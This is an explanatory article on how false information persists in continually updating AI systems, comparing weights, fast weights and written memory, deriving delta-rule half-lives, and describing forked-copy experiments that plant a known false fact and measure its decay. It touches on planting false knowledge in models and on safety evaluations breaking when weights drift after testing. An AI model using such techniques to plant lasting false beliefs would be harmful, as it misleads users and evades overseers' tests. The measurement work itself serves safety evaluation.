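# Persistent errors in continually updating AI models and how to measure them

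## What a continually updating model is and what counts as a wrong adaptation

A continually updating model is an AI system whose inputs change its stored state while people are using it, and those changes affect its later behaviour. The language models at the core of the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not work this way. A language model is a large neural network, a huge set of numbers called weights or parameters that turn an input text into an output text. The developer sets these numbers in training and then leaves them fixed. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) summarises the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

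A model that isn't updated after training in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake that the same user has corrected a hundred times. A system that takes in corrections can stop repeating the mistake, but it can also take in false information and keep repeating that. How long it does so depends a good deal on where it stored the information.

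### Where the change is stored

Suppose an assistant drafts invoices for a small firm. One client, a German manufacturer, pays in euros. The client forwards an email containing a supplier's quotation in dollars, and the assistant wrongly learns that the client should be billed in dollars.

That error could sit in the slow weights, the model's ordinary trained parameters, which change through fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). The startup Trajectory sells this as a service. According to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a TechCrunch report, a business connects a freely available model to its own software and collects feedback on the answers, which Trajectory uses to retrain the model. A change to slow weights lasts until later training changes the same numbers again. An operator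 who kept a copy of the old weights can restore it, but loses everything useful the model has learned since. The change is hard to read from the weights because no single number stores "dollars", and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, nobody can yet reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. Users of a hosted model can neither restore old weights nor inspect the current ones, so they have to ask the operator.

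Fast weights are a small set of parameters that the model rewrites while it reads. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes one such system, called large-chunk test-time training. It cuts a text into consecutive chunks, writes associations from each chunk into the fast weights using a rule whose settings were learned in earlier training, and reads the next chunk with the updated weights. The slow parameters stay fixed, and the fast weights return to their starting values when the text ends. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) applies the same idea to text that the model needs for a while, such as a conversation. The system encodes the text in the weights, drops it from the input, answers from the changed weights, and later resets them to restore the original model. Whoever runs the system can therefore easily undo a fast-weight error, though inspecting it is about as impractical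 as with slow weights. By default, the currency error would last until the end of the conversation. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues even class the whole technique as in-context learning, the ordinary use a model makes of the text in front of it, because the model keeps nothing it acquired once that text is gone.

The third place is written memory, which is text or records that the system keeps outside its parameters and retrieves in later tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an "auto memory" that takes notes on a user's preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. A note lasts until a person or the system itself deletes or rewrites it. Written memory is by far the easiest kind of state to inspect because, as *Panini* (2026) points out, each record can be checked, updated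 or removed on its own. A person can delete the line "bills in dollars", for example, but has to open the file to find it.

Some sources classify these systems differently. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts them by whether they adapt through the text of the current session, an external store or the parameters. Fast weights don't fit neatly into this scheme, because they are parameters that last only for a session. Sources also disagree about what counts as "continual learning". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay reserves the term for changes to weights and explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues count both. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also includes memory and skill libraries. The broader definition is more useful for tracing errors, because a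 mistake in a stored note can produce the same wrong output, such as an incorrect invoice, as a mistake in the weights.

### What is in use in late 2026

Written memory is common in commercial chat products. Hornstein describes ChatGPT as remembering details about its users, and the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that most chat platforms now have some textual memory.

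Companies also sell slow-weight updating, but to a narrower group of customers. Harvey and Rogo, which make AI tools for lawyers and financial analysts, already use Trajectory's platform, UA.News reports. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a friendly interview by an investor, the founders of Engram describe training a separate model for each team using adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a larger model. Cursor, which makes programming tools, releases a retrained version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

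The general-purpose models that most companies rent are different. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) describes them as not learning continuously from a firm's knowledge, so staff must guide them repeatedly, like new employees. Noeri, a laboratory founded by two Stanford professors, made the same complaint in its launch announcement in November. Both companies are selling a remedy, so their claims deserve some skepticism. Still, the claims match the account in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* from January, which also reported a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. If it has been solved, the solution has not reached the models these companies complain about.

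Fast weights remain mainly a research subject, though some commercial models may already contain related layers. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and current papers still mostly test it on modest models. *Select-TTT* (2026), for instance, runs its updates inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, puts a small self-updating memory module beside a fixed core model. Models that edit their own slow weights are further off. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights did so, improving by at most 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems. The newspaper found no independent replication, and every session started from the original weights, so a bad edit could not carry over into the next session.

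### What makes an adaptation wrong

A wrong adaptation is an update that makes some of a system's later outputs worse than they would have been without it. The outputs don't have to be perfect. If an assistant guessed a client's currency wrong half the time before an update and still does afterward, the update has done no harm.

The notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues makes this exact. They write the system's internal state as $z$ and treat its output to an input $x$ as a random draw from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$. Let $z_0$ be the state without the update, $z_1$ the state with it, and $\ell(y, x)$ the cost of giving output $y$ to input $x$. The effect of the update on $x$ is then

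$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid z_1, x)}[\ell(y,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid z_0, x)}[\ell(y,x)]$$

and a positive value means that the update made things worse. The averages matter because the same state can give different answers to the same request, so one dollar invoice proves little. Suppose a wrong currency costs 1 and a right one costs 0. If the assistant without the update drafts 2 invoices in 100 in dollars, and with it 90 in 100, the effect is 0.88.

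Nearly every update to slow weights would be a wrong adaptation under a literal reading of the definition, since almost any change to them makes some output slightly worse. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which later inputs count and how large an effect must be to distinguish it from the variation between repeated runs. An update can contain a wrong adaptation and still be good on balance. For example, the same forwarded email may also have correctly taught the assistant the client's new address.

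Some other failures look much the same from outside. The plainest is the ordinary mistake: the assistant drafts one invoice in dollars by a slip, the user fixes it, and the system stores nothing. The state is what it was, so the effect on later work is zero. (If the assistant files the faulty draft in a folder that it later reads, the slip has become an update after all.)

Forgetting is harder to distinguish from a wrong adaptation, because it also makes the model do worse than it would have done without the update. Training a network on a new task can badly damage its performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic interference. An assistant might lose the client's euro setting this way. But the two problems produce different errors. An assistant that has forgotten a fact asks for it or guesses, so its wrong answers tend to vary. After a wrong adaptation, they tend towards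 the one answer that the update taught. A forgotten fact only needs to be taught again, while a false one has to be removed. A single update can do both kinds of damage if a new, false note overwrites a correct one.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites several findings that networks which seem to have forgotten a task often still hold much of the information internally, and recover the task with fairly light retraining. An error can presumably also disappear from a model's outputs while remaining in its weights, so one correct invoice is weak evidence that the error is gone.

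An adaptation can also be right when the system makes it and become wrong later. Suppose the client really did pay in dollars until June and then switched to euros. The effect of the update was negative at first, meaning an improvement, but turned positive after June even though the assistant had not changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes this kind of drift, where the task stays the same but the world changes, as the more common form of change in deployed systems. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems improve over a sequence of tasks, found that memory modules introduced both "spurious generalizations and stale beliefs", and that accumulated state often hurt performance. Its sequences ran to tens of tasks in six domains, and it included no system that updates weights, so the result covers only short histories and text-based memory.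 To distinguish stale adaptations from ones that were wrong from the start, researchers need a record of what was true at the time of the update. Without one, they would count adaptations that became outdated as learning errors.

### What can become of the error

Return to the assistant in which "dollars" has just replaced "euros", and let it carry on working.

The error may fade without anyone correcting it. The operator retrains the assistant every night on other clients' invoices, and over some weeks the share of dollar drafts falls from 90 in 100 back to 2. Unrelated updates can gradually undo an error in slow weights because the same numbers store many different lessons. A note in a file does not fade this way. Newer notes may displace it from the search results, but it is still in the file, and the right query can retrieve it.

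The error may also persist through any number of unrelated updates and disappear only when something contradicts it. For example, the client replies, "We pay in euros," the system updates on this, and its drafts are correct from then on. That correction might take a day for an invoice that the client reads, but a year for a figure in a report that nobody checks.

Sometimes the correction only partly works, and the error that remains is called the residue. For example, the assistant may issue invoices in euros again but still convert this client's payments from dollars in its cash-flow forecast. Or 5 in 100 drafts may still come out in dollars, compared with 2 in 100 originally. A tester who repeats only the request that prompted the correction will not see the faulty forecast.

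Finally, the error may produce new copies of itself. Suppose the assistant refreshes its client profiles each month by reading the invoices on file. It finds twelve dollar invoices to this client, all of which it wrote itself, and writes a new note: "bills in dollars." If someone deletes the original note in April, the May refresh will create another from the invoices. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe more generally how a system's outputs influence its next inputs, and how stored content reinforces itself by biasing what the system retrieves. They suggest, by analogy with other dynamical systems, that this is plausible, but they did not measure it.

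What happens to an error also depends on the system and the inputs it receives. The same false note may last a week in a firm whose clients complain promptly and for years in one whose clients don't, and a copy that the monthly refresh produced may fade later. Any finding about persistence, meaning that the effect is still measurable after a stated number of later updates, therefore has to name the system and the stream of inputs as well as the error.

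### Why a test of one snapshot does not answer the question

The usual way to check an AI model is to test a fixed copy of it before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay points out that this assumes users will get the model that was tested. If a government safety institute reports on a model whose weights then change with use, users get a succession of different models, none of which the report describes. Barez's example is a programming assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have honest reasons, so the updates teach the assistant that objections are usually legitimate, and it refuses less and less. The original refusal test then no longer describes the assistant, even though nobody has attacked it.

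Even a test run today can't show whether an error is persistent. Suppose it finds that 40 of 100 drafts use dollars. The error may be fading, holding steady until somebody objects, left over after a correction last week, or growing as new copies accumulate. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about successful learning. It notes that a changed store or a better score on one task can occur without any durable change in behaviour, so it calls for evidence that the change survives delay and interference, can be revised when it should be, and carries over to other tasks. Likewise, showing that an error persists requires a series of measurements along one history, compared with the same history without the update.

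A system that learns from use also learns from being tested, so repeated testing can change the system being measured. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing the learning at regular intervals and testing the system during each pause. They acknowledge that the ideal, testing after every step, is infeasible when a system adapts often and separately for each user.

Barez himself grants that the snapshot argument has a limit, because a test stays valid until the next discrete update. If a model's weights change only from one checkpoint (a saved version) to the next, the operator can test it at every checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues describe doing this with Composer before each release. If the operator asks the same questions each time and keeps the old versions, the results show how an error changes over time. This works only for errors that the questions happen to cover, and almost any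 general test would miss an error about one client's billing currency. Many products in late 2026 also combine fixed weights with notes that change from one conversation to the next, and testing the checkpoint doesn't examine those notes.

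## Calculating how long an error should last

Researchers can calculate in advance how long an error will last in a simple memory consisting of a single matrix of fast weights with a one-line update rule. Some language models contain layers close to this memory, so testers can compare their measurements with the calculation. If an error in a real system lasts ten times longer than calculated, something besides the basic update must be preserving it.

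### The delta rule

The matrix $S$ stores pairs of vectors (lists of numbers). In each pair, the key $k$ represents what the information is about, such as the German client's billing currency, and the value $v$ represents the information itself, such as "euros". Multiplying the matrix by a key gives $Sk$, the value the memory currently returns for that key. All keys here have length 1, so the dot product of two keys measures their similarity. It is 1 for identical keys and 0 for orthogonal ones.

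To store a pair, the system makes the update

$$S \leftarrow S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top$$

The term $v - Sk$ is the prediction error, the gap between the new value and the value the memory currently returns. Multiplying it by $k^\top$, the key written as a row, gives a matrix that changes what the memory returns for $k$ and for other keys in proportion to their similarity to $k$. The write strength $\beta$ sets how much of the gap the update closes, so 1 closes all of it and 0.5 closes half. This is the delta rule, which dates from 1960. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) brought it into language models as a layer, now known as DeltaNet, in which the network computes the key, value and write strength from its input.

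Now take two identical copies of the memory and write a false entry into only one of them. Call these forked copies. Let $S_A$ be the copy with the error, $S_B$ the copy without it, and $D = S_A - S_B$ the difference. Both copies then receive the same later stream of keys, values and write strengths. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$D \leftarrow D + \beta(v - S_A k)k^\top - \beta(v - S_B k)k^\top = D\,(I - \beta kk^\top)$$

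where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The value $v$ has cancelled out. How fast the difference shrinks depends only on the keys and write strengths of the later entries, and not at all on what those entries claim.

A later message that repeats the falsehood ("this client pays in dollars") shrinks $D$ exactly as much as one that corrects it. The repeated falsehood pulls the clean copy towards dollars too, so the two copies end up agreeing on the wrong currency. $D$ measures the effect of one particular update, so a tester who also wants to know whether the memory is right has to check that separately.

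### Half-lives in a small memory

Suppose the false entry was written at key $k_0$, and let $\beta = 0.5$. Every later write at $k_0$ halves the error in what the memory returns there, so ten writes leave about 0.1% of it. A write at an orthogonal key removes none of the error, so if the keys for all the other clients are orthogonal to $k_0$, a thousand invoices to them leave the dollar error unchanged. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) makes the general point that interference under the delta rule depends only on the overlap between keys.

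Suppose the correction keeps arriving at a key that only partly overlaps $k_0$, with a similarity of 0.3, perhaps because the client mentions euros only when discussing tax forms. Each write can remove only the part of the error that lies along the new key, which is $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the error measured at $k_0$. The first write removes 4.5% of the error, the second removes 2.25%, and the total never exceeds 9%, however many writes follow. Checking the memory at the new key would be misleading, because the error there starts at 30% of its full strength and halves with every write, so the correction soon appears to have worked.

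A real stream contains many different keys. If they point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average of $kk^\top$ is $I/d$, and the average write multiplies $D$ by $1 - \beta/d$. With 64 dimensions and $\beta = 0.5$ the half-life is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - 0.5/64)} \approx 88 \text{ writes}$$

and with 128 dimensions it is about 177. That is the half-life of the average error at $k_0$. Each write also moves a little of the error onto other keys, so the overall (root-mean-square) size of $D$ takes longer to halve, about 118 writes in 64 dimensions.

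Under the plain delta rule, an error fades only if a later key overlaps with its key. Many newer layers add a decay factor, multiplying the whole matrix by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1 at each step. The difference then follows $D \leftarrow \alpha D(I - \beta kk^\top)$. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the error halves in about 69 steps even if every later key is orthogonal to it. A step is usually one token (a word or part of a word), so 69 steps is only a few sentences. The decay affects everything in the matrix, so the client's correct address fades just as fast as the wrong currency. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a state-wide operation that gives up some of the delta rule's selectivity.

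The table shows the share of the original error that remains at $k_0$, with $\beta = 0.5$ throughout. Each row is a short persistence curve, which shows the share of an error's initial effect that remains as later updates accumulate.

| Later writes | After 1 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same key | 50% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| One key with similarity 0.3 | 95.5% | 91% | 91% |
| Random keys, 64 dimensions (average) | 99.2% | 92% | 46% |
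| Orthogonal keys | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Orthogonal keys, decay 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Random keys, decay 0.99 (average) | 98.2% | 84% | 17% |

A hundred writes with random keys remove more of the error than a related correction repeated a hundred times. The repeated correction removes more at first, but it acts in only one direction, while random keys eventually cover every direction.

These numbers depend heavily on the settings. According to the review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), designers typically let $\beta$ range up to 2. At 1.5, a write at the same key multiplies the error by $-0.5$, so the error halves and reverses direction. The calculation has to use the trained model's decay factor, because training can change it a lot. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), units that started with a decay of about 0.99 had a median half-life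 of about 1.5 tokens after training.

Other layers don't follow the delta rule. Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 add each new pair to a decayed matrix without subtracting what the memory already returns (*Gated DeltaNet-2*, 2026), so the difference follows $D \leftarrow \alpha D$. A correction adds the right value without removing the wrong one, and only decay removes the error. The difference doesn't always shrink, however. *KDA+* (2026) traces instability in Gated DeltaNet-2, which uses separate gates for erasing and writing, to updates that amplify the stored state. It proposes a symmetric form of erasing that cannot amplify the state.

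### When the model supplies its own targets

So far the value $v$ has come from outside the system. A system that performs test-time adaptation, which means updating on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, has no outside value, so it uses its own output instead. If it sets $v = Sk$, the prediction error is zero and the matrix doesn't change, so the false entry stays permanently, however often its key comes up. The earlier formula for $D$ no longer applies, because the two copies now have different targets.

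Systems that train on their own outputs often sharpen them first, turning a slight preference into a definite answer. Suppose the memory returns a single number for the client, where $+1$ means dollars and $-1$ means euros, and the target is whichever of the two is nearer. The copy with the error returns $+0.1$ and the clean copy $-0.1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, they move to $+0.55$ and $-0.55$, then to $+0.775$ and $-0.775$. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1.55 in two updates and approaches 2. If the error had left both copies on the euro side, at $-0.1$ and $-0.4$, both would move toward $-1$ and the gap would halve with each update. In this toy example, a sharpened error grows only if it changed the system's answer, and otherwise shrinks toward zero.

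Language models can face the same issue. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps training on the text in its context, including its own output once it has generated enough to fill a batch. If the model samples tokens from its own probabilities, the expected update is zero, which is the $v = Sk$ case with added noise. If it always picks the most likely token, it sharpens the targets.

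In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) worked out how far errors can grow over repeated rounds of this kind. Their procedure starts with a classifier trained on labelled data. In each later period, the current classifier labels new, slightly different data, and a fresh classifier trains on those labels.

Their main result covers linear classifiers choosing between two classes, with the size of the weights capped at $R$. It assumes that the proportions of the two classes stay fixed, that inputs aren't too large on average, and that in every period some allowed classifier does well. It also assumes that the data for each class moves by a distance $\rho$ of less than $1/R$ between periods, where $1/R$ is the margin the classifier tries to keep between the classes. Their loss, $L$, runs from 0 to 1 and also penalises correct answers given with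 too little margin. One round of self-training then gives, with high probability,

$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + L^* + \text{sampling error}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new data, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows. The multiplier is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the data moves by a fifth of the margin each time, the multiplier is 2.5. A classifier that starts with a loss of 1% then has a guaranteed ceiling of 98% after four rounds, even with unlimited data, which is hardly a guarantee.

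To show that the exponential growth can occur, Kumar and colleagues construct a stream that satisfies their assumptions and in which the loss doubles every two rounds until it reaches one half. If the data doesn't move, the loss grows at most linearly. If each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the shifts are small, the data is unlimited and the classifier starts close to the best one, it stays the best one and no error accumulates. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later presented an improved analysis of the same procedure. All these results concern the total error rate, so they don't give the lifetime of any individual mistake. A classifier could keep a steady 5% error rate whether it replaced all its mistakes each month or never corrected any.

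The theory does match the toy memory on one point. A classifier trained on its own probabilities ("soft" labels) already minimises the loss, so the training doesn't change it. Hard labels do change it, and in experiments by Kumar and colleagues on gradually rotated images of handwritten digits, self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. Sharpening therefore can't just be switched off as a safety measure, because it also lets the system keep up with real changes. Over a long enough stream, sharpening may still lead to adaptation collapse, where the model gives only a few different answers across all inputs.

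### What trained test-time-training layers do

A test-time-training layer generalises the matrix memory. For each token, learned projections produce a key, a value and a query. The layer takes a gradient step, which changes its fast weights slightly to reduce a loss linking the key to the value. It then passes the query through the updated weights to get its output. Ordinary training beforehand sets the slow weights so that these steps are useful. If the fast weights are a single matrix and the loss is the squared error $\tfrac12\|Sk - v\|^2$, the gradient step is exactly the delta rule. Tandon and colleagues use the model's final next-token loss instead, so their version doesn't store a value for each key, and the half-lives above don't directly apply.

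Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, examined which released layers contain the term that makes the delta rule correct itself. Some don't. The configurations of LaCT (the large-chunk method described earlier) and ViTTT (an image model) that Hu discusses use a dot-product loss, $-v^\top Sk$, which rewards agreement between the returned value and the target. For a single matrix its gradient step adds $\beta vk^\top$ and subtracts nothing, so $D$ never changes. (With several layers of fast weights the step can depend on the current weights in other ways, but it still has no prediction-error term.)

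Speed is one reason to leave the term out. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, drop it during training because it depends on the current weights, which prevents them from processing many tokens in parallel. They restore it at inference by fitting a regression to the prompt, then reset the weights after each sample. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes two versions of its hidden-layer update, one that sums writes without erasing any and one that erases stale writes as the delta rule does.

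Layers whose updates only add need another way to limit what builds up. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that LaCT's fast weights drift when it reconstructs scenes from several chunks of images, so they pulled the important weights back towards an anchor after each chunk. Their best-performing anchor was a running average of the fast weights. An error that lasted several chunks would enter that average, and the pull would then help preserve it. An anchor fixed at the starting weights would instead make errors fade.

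The TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP models that Hu measured use squared error, but they first rescale the prediction to a standard mean and spread, a step called LayerNorm. At initialization, this step almost completely cancels the part of the update that comes from the prediction. Training restores some of it. In three trained models, that part was on average 25 to 32% of the size of the full gradient.

Hu tested how much the prediction-derived part of each write matters by running two TTT-Linear models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. Removing that part and rescaling the rest of each write to the original size raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.8 to 2.9%. Freezing the fast weights entirely raised perplexity by a factor of 4.2 to 4.5. These models rely heavily on writing to their memory, but on this text they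 gain little from subtracting what the memory already predicts.

The experiment doesn't show that such models can't get rid of old errors. The rest of the update still depends on the current weights through LayerNorm, so the models might revise entries by that route. The novel also doesn't test contradictory facts, and both models may have seen it in training. The removal generally hurt performance more later in each 2,048-token window, which is consistent with a build-up of stale entries, but Hu notes that other accumulating effects would also fit this pattern.

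The study's synthetic tests measure overwriting in a plain 128-dimensional memory. Each trial stored an old value and then a new one under noisy versions of the same key, and scored how much closer the result was to the new value than to the old. With $\beta = 1$ and no noise, the delta rule scored 0.999, almost the maximum. Its score fell to 0.738 when noise lowered the similarity between the two keys to about 0.76, and to 0.128 when the similarity was about 0.16. Purely additive writing scored about zero at every noise level because it doesn't give the later value more weight.

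The smaller the write strength $\beta$, the more writes a memory needs to replace an old value. If a memory stores an old value three times and then a new one three times at $\beta = 0.5$, it scores 0.87 by Hu's formula. At $\beta = 0.01$, it needs about 207 writes of each to reach the same score. Typical step sizes in the layers of the smaller TTT-Linear model ranged from about 0.001 to 0.04. Under the plain delta rule, those step sizes would give half-lives of 16 to 500 rewrites of the same key, but Hu warns against reading these as revision times because LayerNorm changes the dynamics.

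Trained layers also may not store keys and values in the sense the arithmetic assumes. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found that extra gradient steps made LaCT fit its key-value pairs better but predict text worse. When they retrained it with the gradient reversed, so that each step made the fit worse, perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version. Replacing queries with keys also made little difference. They conclude that these layers mix features and don't memorise anything at test time.

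Hu's partial answer is that, with a dot-product loss, the rest of the network can undo a reversed gradient by reversing the sign of the layer's output, so equal performance doesn't show that memory is absent. I find this convincing for the reversed gradient, but it doesn't explain the findings about extra steps and queries.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The values cancelled in the formula for $D$ because both copies received identical keys, values and write strengths. In a deep network, these soon start to differ between the copies. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layers below, so if a lower layer still holds part of the error, the layers above it receive different inputs in the two copies. Suppose this keeps the copies' values a distance $\delta$ apart. With $\beta = 0.5$, each write at the same key halves the old difference and adds half of $\delta$,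 so the difference settles at $\delta$ instead of shrinking to zero.

The similarity between keys is also hard to guess from the text. Two sentences about the same client may produce nearly identical keys or nearly orthogonal ones, depending on what the slow weights have learned. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) trained a DeltaNet model to answer questions about facts from thousands of tokens earlier, some of which had since changed. They adjusted only the slow weights and kept the delta rule the same. The model scored 83.5% on a test of finding one fact in a long text, while a model trained on the same events without the questions scored 80.2%. The test measures how well a model keeps facts, not how well it replaces them, but the result shows that two models with the same update rule can differ in how well they retain information.

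Processing text in chunks also changes how long an error lasts. The TTT-Linear code computes all 16 updates in a chunk from the weights at the start of the chunk. Under the plain rule, 16 chunked writes at the same key with $\beta = 0.04$ would leave 36% of an error, compared with 52% if the layer made them one at a time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the chunked writes would multiply the error by $-7$.

Some designs keep a second store as well. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) adds a small exact memory for the tokens that cause the largest writes. A surprising falsehood is a likely candidate for it, and a copy there wouldn't shrink along with $D$. (A surprising correction would be a likely candidate too.)

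Even an accurate value for $D$ isn't enough to predict what the system will do. An assistant that picks the likelier currency may switch back to euros while half of the error remains, or it may keep writing "dollars" because of the last 2% of the error.

For slow weights, a similar formula holds only while the two copies stay close. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the same loss, the difference between their weights follows roughly $D \leftarrow (I - \eta H)D$, where $H$ is a matrix describing how the loss curves in each direction. Errors persist in flat directions, as they do at orthogonal keys, and grow in directions where the loss curves downwards. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion rows and columns, and it changes as the model trains. Researchers therefore plant a false fact in a language model's weights and measure how long it lasts.

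## Planting a known error and comparing two copies of the model

The comparison of forked copies used to derive the formula for $D$ can also be run as an experiment on a real system. A tester who plants an error knows what it is and when it entered the system, which people rarely know about errors in a live product.

### The procedure

The tester first saves the complete state, meaning everything that affects how the system behaves or learns. For slow weights, this includes the state of the random-number generator and of the optimizer, the part of the training program that sizes each weight change. *Engram Injection* (2026), a study of how language models store facts that change over time, saved both with the adapter weights and checked this by interrupting and resuming a training run. The loss matched at every step, and the final weights had the same hash, a digital fingerprint that would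 almost certainly change if any number differed. For an assistant with written memory, the saved state must also include the notes and the search index.

The tester then loads the saved state twice and gives one copy the false item the way the system normally learns, because editing the weights by hand might store the error differently. For the invoice assistant, the tester would forward a misleading email. The other copy should get a harmless email of similar length, since otherwise the copies could differ simply because one trained on an extra email. The tester also has to check that the false item changed the first copy's answers, because an error the copy never learned would look like one that faded at once.

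Both copies now process the same later stream, and at intervals chosen beforehand the tester puts the same questions to each. If $\Delta_n$ is the effect of the error after $n$ later updates, averaged over the questions, the persistence curve is

$$P(n) = \frac{\Delta_n}{\Delta_0}$$

In the earlier example, the copy with the error used dollars in 90 of 100 drafts and the clean copy in 2, an effect of 0.88. Two hundred updates later, the counts are 50 and 28. The firm has since taken on several American clients, which has pushed both copies towards dollars. The effect is now 0.22, or 25% of what it was. A tester without the clean copy would compare 50 with the original 2 and conclude that 55% of the error remained.

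*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) used this basic design. It continued training from one saved checkpoint twice, once with injected examples and once without, and tested whether the two models' predictions could be told apart.

The intervals between tests matter because the curve may not have the single half-life that it has in the simplest delta-rule cases. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) planted facts that conflicted with what a model already knew, then continued training it on other material. The model forgot them quickly at first, but then the forgetting levelled off. Even when the model had seen a planted fact only ten times, it still produced some of the key words after 10,000 further training steps. A half-life fitted to the first few measurements would have predicted almost nothing left by then. It therefore makes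 sense to test often at the start and to continue long after the curve looks flat.

### Chance, feedback and the act of testing

Two copies can differ by chance. If each drafts 100 invoices and about half are in dollars, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and 14 points is 16% of the original effect in the example. Drafting 400 invoices with each copy halves the standard error.

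More drafts don't help with the randomness of training. Two runs that take the same examples in a different order end up with different weights, so an error might persist in one pair of copies but disappear in another. The tester has to repeat the fork with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and different false items. Running some pairs in which neither copy gets a false item also helps, because the gap between those copies shows how much difference to expect when no error has been planted.

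Giving both copies identical inputs shows how long the stored change lasts when the system never sees its own output. But a live assistant may reread the invoices it wrote. To include this feedback, the tester lets each copy file its own drafts and learn from them. The copies' inputs then diverge, partly because of the error and partly by chance, so this version of the test needs more pairs of copies. Running both versions can show how much the feedback matters. If 10% of the effect remains after a month of identical inputs but 60% remains when each copy reads its own invoices, feedback accounts for most of that 60%.

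A system can also learn from being tested, so the safest method is to make a temporary copy for each test, switch off learning in the copy, ask it the questions and then delete it. This takes few computing resources for a file of notes and more for a large model.

### Which questions to ask

Five sets of questions cover most of what a planted error can do.

| Probe set | Example after planting "bills in dollars" | What a lasting difference shows |
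|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Which currency does the client pay in? | The system can still state the error |
| Paraphrase | Do we send this client euro invoices? | The error doesn't depend on one wording |
| Application | Draft the client's October invoice. | The error affects real work |
| Connected facts | Which clients expose us to the dollar exchange rate? | The error has spread to related answers |
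| Unrelated facts | When is the Danish client's payment due? | The update caused wider damage |

Testing only direct recall can overestimate the error's influence. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught language models invented facts and graded the answers in two ways. The strict grade required the correct conclusion, while the lenient grade also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. When they trained a model by repeating one sentence, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one. The model could often recite a fact that it couldn't use, so an error learned this way would do less harm in practice than a recall test suggests.

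Tests of direct recall can also miss damage. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, planted 1,320 short texts in language models, using a separate training run for each. In each run, the text filled one of the eight places in each of 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion, and after training on it the model also used "vermilion" for polluted water, sand and human skin, which questions about joy alone would not have revealed.

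Sun and colleagues therefore kept two scores, both of which divide the probability of the key word after training by its probability before. The memorisation score uses the planted text as the prompt, and the priming score averages over other prompts on the same theme, such as colours. A high score can be misleading. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but users will still hardly ever see the word.

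### Twenty invented facts in sequence

The main experiment by O'Neill and colleagues shows what happens to facts planted in slow weights when more facts are added. They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, one at a time. Most contradicted ordinary knowledge. One, for example, was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a fresh adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. The original model got 4% of questions about the facts right under lenient grading, and 91% when it had the fact in its prompt.

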